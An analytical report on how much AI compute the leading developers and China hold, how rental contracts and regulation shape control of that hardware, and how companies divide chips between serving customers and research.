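China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on whether one counts by owner, user or location. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and its ownership model gives a range of roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the 660,000 estimate to official purchases brings the Chinese-owned share to about 8%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts capacity that Chinese companies rent remotely, and arrives at about an eighth of the world's compute. According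 to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs and production records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A data centre in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company counts towards ChinaTalk's figure but not towards the 8% or the 10%.

Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. For example, it credits all of Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI, although outside investors own part of it. Developers are also starting to buy chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom. In March 2026, Broadcom's chief executive mentioned one gigawatt of TPUs for that year, which Epoch AI estimates is about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, they would have more computing capacity than everything Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

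### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100e

OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses, so ownership data is of little use for measuring its computing capacity. But OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its computing fleet, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to numbers of chips in two stages.

Epoch AI first estimates how much power the computing equipment could draw. It gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's figures refer to equipment power and a 10% chance that they cover whole sites, in which case it divides them by between 1.1 and 1.7. It allows 50 megawatts either way for rounding. It also allows for an error in OpenAI's total of about 10% in one direction or 20% in the other, leaning slightly towards a higher true figure. The middle estimate is 1,950 megawatts.

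The second stage works out which chips drew that power, and it needs more assumptions:

- OpenAI used Nvidia chips almost exclusively. It had signed deals for other makers' chips, but Epoch AI assumes that none had reached a significant scale by the end of 2025.
- It rented on long contracts, so chips that joined the fleet stayed in it.
- The chips it added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales outside China, after a delay for installation of between half a quarter and two quarters.
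- An H100 needs 1,275 watts, including its share of the server around it, and a Blackwell chip in the commonest system needs 1,833. Other computing equipment adds about 14%.

With that overhead, an H100 uses about 1,454 watts and a Blackwell chip about 2,090. One megawatt can therefore run 688 H100s, or 478 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 1,210 H100e. Dividing Epoch AI's year-end estimates by the disclosed power shows that how much computing a megawatt provides depends heavily on the year OpenAI added it.

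| Period | Power added (MW) | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2023 | 200 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 400 | 283,000 | 708 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 1,357,000 | 1,044 |
| Total | 1,900 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

OpenAI's early fleet included older A100s, which do much less computing per watt. Nearly everything Nvidia sold in 2024 was from the Hopper generation, and OpenAI's figure for that year is close to the H100's 688 per megawatt. The 2025 figure falls between those for Hopper and Blackwell, so OpenAI added many chips from both generations.

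The 2025 chip mix is also the weakest part of the estimate. Nvidia's customers were switching to Blackwell during the year, so a longer delay between sale and installation means fewer Blackwell chips running in December. Uncertainty about this delay alone can lower the estimate by 17% or raise it by 16%. With all uncertainties included, the 90% range is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e.

The estimate of power needed per chip is better supported, because it can be checked against CoreWeave's figures. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 chips, nearly all of them Hoppers, and 290 megawatts during 2024. That is 1,472 watts per chip, close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI derives from server specifications. As noted earlier, OpenAI's cloud spending suggests a similar total.

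Neither method counts the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter, which would be over 400,000 H100e.

OpenAI's reported spending gives some indication of how it divided its fleet, which a power figure cannot show. About $8 billion of its compute spending in 2025, roughly half, went to research, and Epoch AI takes this to mean about 900,000 H100e. The research share was about 74% in 2024. It fell because the cost of serving users more than quadrupled, from $1.8 billion to about $8 billion, while research spending grew by around 60%, from $5 billion.

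### The other four developers

Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026.

| Developer, December 2025 | H100e in use | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
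| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

"In use" here means available to the developer and running. Epoch AI does not model how busy the chips are, so it counts a chip that has no work all week the same as one that trains a model continuously.

Anthropic has published no power figure, so Epoch AI's estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Because a company raising money has reasons to understate a competitor's capacity, Epoch AI widens the range of its estimate. It assumes that about half the power went to Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, at 977. The blended figure is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19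 million H100e.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with Anthropic as its sole or main user. An Amazon site in Mississippi that probably also served Anthropic had another 200,000. With the other chips Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google, a total above a million is easy to believe. Anthropic's spending fits that total less well, because it spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025 as OpenAI did. Cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year could each explain part of the gap.

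In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the chips serving Claude customers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total. By September, it had concluded that these chips made up only about 10% of Anthropic's compute. It had also concluded that Anthropic records the whole sale and pays for the chips, so its compute bill probably already includes them. If so, these sales do not inflate Anthropic's research share.

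For Google DeepMind, the hard part is how Google divides its own fleet. Google owned about 5.0 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were running. Google's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main model, as well as chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic. Epoch AI credits DeepMind with 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

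$$5.0\ \text{million} \times 0.69 \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.6\ \text{million}$$

Both percentages are estimates, not disclosed figures. The first relies partly on an upper limit drawn from Anthropic, which sold more AI to businesses than Google did and probably needed less than a million H100e to serve all its customers. Gemini's business customers therefore probably needed less than a million too. The evidence for the second is weaker. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development of all kinds. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute, but that is hard to believe if the cloud business took half, because only a tenth would be left for consumer Gemini, search, advertising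 and everything else.

DeepMind's figure also depends on an uncertain estimate of TPU sales. Without the 36% upward revision in January 2026, the same formula would give about 1.3 million.

Of Meta's 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of those, plus some rented chips, to Meta Superintelligence Labs. The rest run recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that spending included buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. The 50% estimate comes from off-hand remarks by analysts on a podcast and from SemiAnalysis's models, and Epoch AI calls its estimated range rough.

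SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain because it has few sites and SpaceX, now a listed company, reports on them. In its fuller documentation, Epoch AI gives 635,000 instead of 615,000 and estimates a one-in-three chance that part of a new Colossus 2 cluster was already running in December.

These ranges are too wide for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. The figures also go out of date quickly. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at Memphis, but it had leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, leaving about 1.1 million for its own AI developers.

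### What used the rest

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. If installation took one quarter, 16 million H100e were running, and the developers' share was 38%. If it took two quarters, only 12 million were running, which would raise the share to 51%. But this overstates their share, because a longer delay also lowers several of the developer estimates. Google and Meta would have fewer chips running, and OpenAI would have fewer Blackwells. Using the low end of Epoch AI's adjustments for each reduces the total to about 5.3 million, or 45% of 12 million. The estimated share therefore stays slightly below half even with the longer delay, but the ranges for the individual developers are wide enough that the true share could be half or more.

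There is little hard evidence about how long chips take to go from sale to use. A chip maker records a sale when it delivers, often to a company that builds servers, and the chip may then spend weeks or months in assembly, transport or storage. CoreWeave reported that it started earning revenue about three months after delivery in early 2025, and "within weeks" by the end of the year. Many early Blackwell cabinets overheated, which delayed installations for months.

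A single average delay can also mislead when sales are growing fast. Epoch AI imagines an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start running immediately. Sold capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100e. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give 6.7 million running, but the true figure in this case would be 11 million.

Under the one-quarter assumption, about 10 million H100e were running outside the five developers. Google's other uses took about 1.8 million, including some capacity rented to Anthropic that is already counted in the five developers' total. Meta's recommendation systems took about 0.8 million, and Chinese companies' official purchases probably came to a similar amount. That leaves over 6 million for which Epoch AI has no breakdown. Epoch AI says the likely users include smaller developers of language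 models, companies running models that anyone can download, and AI for images, audio, biology and robotics. This remainder also includes Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models.

Most of this capacity is on the market in some form, and developers have been renting more of it. The exceptions are systems that earn a lot in their current use. Meta credits its recommendation systems with much of the growth of its advertising business, which brings in over $200 billion a year, so the chips running them are presumably the last it would give up.

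### How long the leading developers can outgrow the total

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. A company that grows faster than the total takes a rising share of it, and a share cannot go above 100%. In May 2026 Epoch AI worked through an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's running compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. After t years, their share is

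$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

If the two companies' combined share grows by a third each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years, and rises from 20% to 80% in 4.8 years. The 20% starting point is reasonable because the medians for the two companies add up to 2.9 million H100e, which is 18% of 16 million and 24% of 12 million. If the combined share of all five developers grew at this rate from 38%, it would reach 100% in less than three and a half years.

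Later figures suggest that the world's stock of computing capacity is growing more slowly than the illustration assumes. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter through chip sales has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while when it starts small, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for the stock, 2.6-fold growth in a year, is already close to that. An older average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is a poor guide to the present because it includes the surge of 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

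For the developers, the latest figures measure spending. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Suppose first that compute grows as fast as spending:

| Developers' growth per year | World's growth per year | Time for share to double | Time from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
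| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |

The answer depends on the ratio of two similar growth rates, so small changes in either can affect it greatly. It also depends on prices. AI chips have typically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, OpenAI's threefold growth in spending would buy nearly fourfold growth in compute. In 2026, however, rental prices rose about 30%, and Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity, so a dollar may have bought no more compute than it did a year earlier.

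Power forecasts support the faster rows of the table. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI takes this to mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in H100e. If that is right, and the world's stock keeps growing about 2.6-fold a year, the two companies' share will double in closer to one and a half years than two and a half.

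Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, their use can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Slower growth would still add a lot of capacity. Even if capital spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and each new generation would do more for the same money.

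## What contracts and laws say about who controls the hardware

A developer can take a larger share of the world's chips only if the chips' owners agree to rent or sell them. The contract then settles who decides what the chips do, for how long, and what it costs either side to leave. Companies keep most of these contracts secret, but SpaceX and Anthropic had to describe some of the largest in 2026 when they prepared to sell shares to the public, and American competition officials have used their legal powers to read others.

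### Terms that decide who directs a chip

| Contract term | What it does | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | Sets chips aside for one customer | Tenant |
| Take-or-pay | Makes the customer pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips | Owner over money, tenant over use |
| Long duration | Fixes access and often price for years | Tenant if rents rise, owner if they fall |
| Termination on notice | Lets a party leave early | Owner in a shortage, tenant in a glut |
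| Exclusivity | Usually bars the customer from using other suppliers | Usually the owner |
| First refusal | Lets a supplier claim new orders before its rivals can | Owner |
| Limits on use | Restricts which jobs or models may run | Owner |
| Investment paid back as cloud spending | Ties a supplier's money to purchases from that supplier | Mostly the owner |

Take-or-pay terms also affect how a developer divides its chips between customers and research. Suppose a developer has reserved 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each and its customers need only 600 of them. The developer pays $800 an hour for the other 400 whether or not it uses them, so its researchers can use them at no extra rent. If the developer paid only for the chips it used, the same experiments would add $800 an hour to its bill.

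Even when a notice clause has the same wording for both parties, it favours whichever one could get a better deal elsewhere. Rents rose in 2026, so these clauses mostly favoured owners that year.

Exclusivity terms sometimes restrict the hardware's owner rather than the customer renting it. In 2020, Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Microsoft could not rent the supercomputer to other customers while that arrangement lasted.

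According to the same report, developers could spend the money they had committed under these contracts on training, inference or storage, so they decided the split between research and serving. In at least one partnership, however, the developer could not launch a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers.

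### SpaceX as Anthropic's landlord

SpaceX trains the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. It also owns Colossus 1, a site with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and on May 6, 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of it. According to SpaceX's preliminary prospectus, released two weeks later and quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, for capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, 2026).

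The final prospectus, in June, put the number of chips at about 325,000. Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 as roughly 300,000 H100e. If the other 105,000 chips were all Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, the whole rental came to about 560,000 H100e. A month has about 730 hours, so the price was

$$\frac{\$1.25\ \text{billion}}{560{,}000 \times 730} \approx \$3.06\ \text{per H100e-hour}$$

Epoch AI assumed a rental price of $1.95 for Anthropic at the end of 2024. The Colossus price is more than 50% higher, which is consistent with the premium Anthropic reports for short-term compute.

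*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, traces how the exit terms changed for the computing capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, so the rental could have ended by early November. By October the companies had enlarged the deal and postponed the earliest possible exit. Anthropic's prospectus describes spending of up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either side can now give 90 days' notice on the two main agreements only after initial periods end in January and March 2027, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

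SpaceX seems to have wanted the short notice period more than Anthropic did. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." On June 1 SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, other customers would readily take the capacity, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. But SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, because it was arguing that it did not have to publish the contract, and a company must normally publish any contract on which its business substantially depends.

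Revenue figures since then weaken that argument. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported in October that the customer was Anthropic. Once all the capacity is delivered, the rent would be about $37 billion a year. OpenAI's compute commitments for all of 2026 came to about $50 billion, so very few companies could take over the whole lease alone, although SpaceX could divide the capacity among several.

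The rental also shows an owner choosing between using chips for its own research and renting them to a customer. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, SpaceX moved its training work to Colossus 2 and described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. Anthropic meant to use the chips mainly to run Claude for subscribers. If Anthropic lost the chips, it would have to limit subscribers' use, find other chips, or take some from research.

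### Anthropic's commitments to other suppliers

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out the terms in the October prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $114.5 billion, minimum | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion, minimum | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
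| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, minimum | To May 2033 | As above, and it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPU capacity | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery 2028–2031 | Amount depends on delivery, price and other conditions |

The first four rows add up to $389.9 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports the same total for these suppliers. Anthropic owes the $269.4 billion in the first three rows whether or not it uses the capacity, with some adjustments and exceptions. Spread evenly over the remaining years, those minimums come to about $35 billion a year. The SpaceX rental, which Anthropic can lose at 90 days' notice, would cost slightly more than that, so in 2027 it may cost as much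 as Anthropic's minimum payments to all three hyperscalers.

Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers up to $42 billion of financing for the rent. Based on a draft of the prospectus, Parekh reports more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports $125.2 billion of rent over five years under Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners secure the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the equipment. The $160 billion and $125.2 billion figures may not cover the same leases.

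The November amendment lists commitments of all kinds totaling about $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion is uncertain because it depends on conditions that the parties have yet to meet or falls under termination rights (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

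That leaves $681.6 billion, or 76%, some of which it may still be possible to cancel. Only $4.3 billion of the uncertain sum falls due in the year to September 2027, but SpaceX would receive more than $31 billion in rent that year if neither side gave notice. Most of that rent therefore can't be part of the uncertain sum. Either the $895.4 billion total counts SpaceX rent only up to the earliest possible exit, or a later notice could still cancel part of the 76%.

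New capacity tends to arrive long after it is ordered. The extra TPUs will not arrive before 2028, at least 14 months after the October filing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a July filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company, for a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery across 2027 and 2028. But Anthropic had capacity within weeks at Colossus, where the chips were already running. A developer therefore has to guess its needs a year or more ahead, or pay extra for machines that someone else will give up. Anthropic Direct reduces the guesswork a little by reserving buildings and power early and leaving the choice of chips until later.

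Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to Anthropic. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. In June 2026 they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, 4% of the minimum Anthropic owes the three hyperscalers. If demand fell, researchers could use the chips that had served those customers at no extra rent, for as long as Anthropic could keep paying for them.

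Some of the money Anthropic uses to pay for computing capacity comes from its suppliers. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions. Amazon bought $5.0 billion and promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion that depend on milestones for compute capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. These terms give Amazon an influence over Anthropic's funding that an ordinary supplier wouldn't have.

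Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it few votes. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus says that its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and that a company owned by the founders will cast 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Agreements also cap Amazon's holding at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the lack of votes probably protects Anthropic more than the caps do.

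### OpenAI's move from one supplier to many

OpenAI began with far less choice because Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, an arrangement the two companies reaffirmed in 2023. The move to Microsoft's machines was slow. FTC staff found a change labelled "move to azure" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud) in OpenAI's public code from December 2020, 17 months after the companies announced the partnership. A developer that wanted to leave its cloud provider could expect a similar delay, and might have to pay for two sets of machines in the meantime.

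Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity ended in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would keep only a right of first refusal over new capacity, which meant OpenAI could use another supplier only if Microsoft had declined the order. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, leaving OpenAI free to choose suppliers for its future growth. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

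Epoch AI reports that OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. By May, Amazon was also selling OpenAI's models on Bedrock. In August, Friar named ten suppliers and partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, CoreWeave and AMD, and wrote that a credible choice among them helps OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline".

OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño, strengthens this position. Friar reports that it processed more per kilowatt at its peak, and with less delay, than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. This is OpenAI's own result, from a comparison that used models anyone can download. A tenant with its own working chip can credibly refuse a high price for serving, but it still needs a factory to make the chip, a data centre to house it, and other companies' chips for training.

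Friar's account is also meant for suppliers and investors, so it naturally stresses OpenAI's freedom. It gives no minimum payments or exit terms, so outsiders can see that OpenAI has many suppliers but not how easily it could leave any of them.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The FTC can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic, and its staff published their findings a year later. The report covers three partnerships:

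| Partnership | Investment by the cloud company | Developer's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These amounts come from press reports and company statements, and most of the detail the staff obtained themselves is blacked out. The staff use the term "circular spending" for the pattern in which a cloud company invests in a developer and the developer spends much of the money on that company's cloud. They found internal documents suggesting that more than one of the five companies saw investments and cloud deals as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that it kept them apart. According to another document, the risk was modest because the cloud company could rent the machines to someone else or use them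 itself if the developer failed.

The staff also looked at how these deals affected everyone else. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts and could not sign long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips at steep discounts, and this was "driving hoarding behavior". Both documents were written during a severe shortage, and the staff did not know whether the first company's position had since improved.

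The report does not conclude whether any of this was illegal. It says the partnerships "could" raise the cost of changing suppliers and "might" lead a cloud company to withhold chips from its partner's competitors. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, was a little firmer, saying such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, before OpenAI gained its other large suppliers and before Anthropic signed most of the contracts described above.

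### Regulators and export controls

The FTC has not brought a public case against any of the three partnerships since the report. Its broader investigation of Microsoft continued under the Trump administration. Fortune (2025) reported that about a third of the questions in one demand for information concerned AI, including whether Microsoft had dropped some of its own work after investing in OpenAI. By February 2026 the agency had sent demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). A separate investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns dangers to consumers, not cloud contracts, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

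The European Commission announced on December 8, 2026 that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure had become the first cloud services covered by the Digital Markets Act, a law that places extra duties on the largest digital platforms (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission had opened its investigations in November 2025 and told both companies its provisional view in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times (*Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns*, 2026).

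Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). They must make it easier for customers to move their data and let them switch between software services on their clouds, or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A third investigation, into whether the DMA suits cloud computing, is still open. The duties make leaving technically easier, but they wouldn't release a developer from a minimum payment or create spare chips for it to move to.

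Export controls determine whether a company can sign a contract for these chips. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most capable AI chips to China, and since 2023 they have also needed one to send them to companies headquartered in China but taking delivery elsewhere. In January 2026 the department began reviewing applications for chips of roughly the H200's class case by case instead of presuming refusal, but it kept the stricter policy for more powerful chips. These rules mainly govern where a chip goes and who takes delivery, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in a third country. The department has revised its rules almost every year, so the January 2026 policy may already be out of date.

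### Do landlords or tenants have the upper hand?

One argument that cloud companies control the hardware is that they also compete with the AI developers who rent it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about Anthropic that help them compete, as Forlini reports. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But FTC staff saw documents showing that cloud companies do receive this kind of information. One followed weekly revenue trends, and one wrote that its partnership was a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. Minimum payments that run for up to a decade and funding that depends on milestones also seem to tie developers closely to these suppliers.

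There is also good evidence that suppliers' control is limited. A supplier that has signed a binding contract with Anthropic can't simply give the chips to its own researchers when the chips become more valuable. Some suppliers would also lose a lot of money if Anthropic stopped paying. One company that exists to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic can also move some work between suppliers, because it has spent years on software that assigns jobs to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips.

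The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different decisions. None of the published terms sets a research share or lets a landlord decide how a developer divides capacity between experiments and customers. The developer makes that choice while a contract lasts, except on chips that a cloud company operates to sell the developer's models. Landlords have more influence over how much capacity a developer will have in two or three years and what it will pay. A long contract delays that influence, but a 90-day clause lets landlords use it soon.

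Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up its SpaceX agreements before any other capacity, because they are expensive and Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute. But nearly all of the $213.8 billion in uncertain commitments falls due after September 2027, and SpaceX can give notice on one agreement from January. If SpaceX gave notice before enough other capacity had arrived, Anthropic would have about three months to replace those chips or decide whether to cut computing for its customers or its researchers.

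## How companies divide scarce chips between customers and research

Contracts mostly leave a developer free to decide how to divide its chips between serving customers and research. Economic theory has a simple rule for that decision, and executives and former employees have described enough cases to show where companies follow it and where they can't.

### The value of the last chip-hour

The marginal value of a chip-hour is what a company would lose if it had one fewer chip-hour for a particular use. For serving customers, that is the profit from the least valuable requests the company still answers, plus whatever it would lose later if those customers left. For research, it is the future profit the company expects from the least promising experiment it still runs.

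Suppose the last hour of serving is worth $7 and the last hour of research is worth $4. Moving an hour from research to serving gains $3. As the company moves more hours, it answers less and less valuable requests and gives up better and better experiments, so the gain shrinks. The company gains most overall when the last hour is worth the same in both uses:

$$V_S'(S) = V_R'(R), \qquad S + R = C$$

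S is the hours used to serve customers, R is the hours used for research, C is the total, and V′ is the value of one more hour in each use.

For example, a hypothetical company has 24,000 chip-hours a day. The first hour spent serving customers is worth $11, and the value falls by 50 cents for every thousand hours added. The first hour of research is worth $8, and the value falls by 25 cents per thousand. The two values are equal, at $5, when each use gets 12,000 hours. Then customer demand rises, and every hour of serving is worth $3 more.

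| Situation | Serving hours | Research hours | Value of last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before demand rises | 12,000 | 12,000 | $5.00 |
| After, with no chips for rent | 16,000 | 8,000 | $6.00 |
| After, with chips for rent at $5.50 | 17,000 | 10,000 | $5.50 |
| After, with chips for rent at $5.00 | 18,000 | 12,000 | $5.00 |
| Research becomes worth $3 more instead, no chips for rent | 8,000 | 16,000 | $7.00 |

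Research loses a third of its hours if the company can't rent more chips, but none if it can rent them at $5. A rise in customer demand therefore displaces research only when extra chips are expensive or unavailable. The last row shows the reverse case, in which AI agents make every hour of research more productive and a company following the rule would take chips away from customers.

Real companies can only approximate this. A customer's payment arrives within weeks, but an experiment may not prove valuable for years, if ever, so companies have to guess what research is worth. They also have to reassign chips in large blocks, because a large training run needs thousands of them together for weeks. The value of each use also changes over the day. An hour of serving customers may be worth almost nothing at four in the morning, which is why it made sense for DeepSeek to lend serving machines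 to its researchers at night.

### Why training and serving might cost about the same

Some training reduces the cost of serving. A developer can train a small model on much more text than usual until it matches a larger one but costs less to run. Epoch AI notes that distilling a large model into a small one has the same effect. A developer can also spend less on training and more on serving, for instance by having the model attempt each problem several times and keeping the best answer.

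In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil used this trade-off to argue that developers should devote similar amounts of compute to training models and to running them. Erdil started by observing that the two already used about the same amount, apparently by coincidence. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one.

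Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training allows it to cut inference tenfold at the same quality, it can use 10 units for each, and the total falls from 101 units to 20. A developer that uses 100 units for training and 1 for inference could save the same amount by making the opposite trade.

The exchange need not be one for one. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that raising training by β powers of ten lets the developer cut inference by α powers of ten. After a step of size t in that direction, the total is

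$$10^{\beta t}\,T + 10^{-\alpha t}\,I$$

At the cheapest split, a very small step in either direction leaves the total unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero at t = 0 gives βT = αI, so training's share is

$$\frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If a tenfold increase in training compute reduces the compute needed for inference a hundredfold, training should get two-thirds of the total. For a company that uses 150 units for each, increasing training compute by about 26% would cut inference compute by about 37%, reducing the total from 300 units to about 283. If the company already used 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same percentage changes would raise the total from 300 to about 315.

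The compute used for training and inference would differ tenfold only if α and β also differed tenfold, and Erdil found no evidence that they do. The exchange rates come from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 survey of techniques, also for Epoch AI. The last column below shows the results of applying Erdil's formula to these rates.

| Technique | Range in training (powers of ten) | Range in inference (powers of ten) | Implied training share |
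|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Removing less useful parts of a model | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Searching ahead, as in game-playing models | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

None of these shares is far from half, but they are approximate because the formula requires the exchange rate at the developer's current position and the table gives only the average over each technique's full range.

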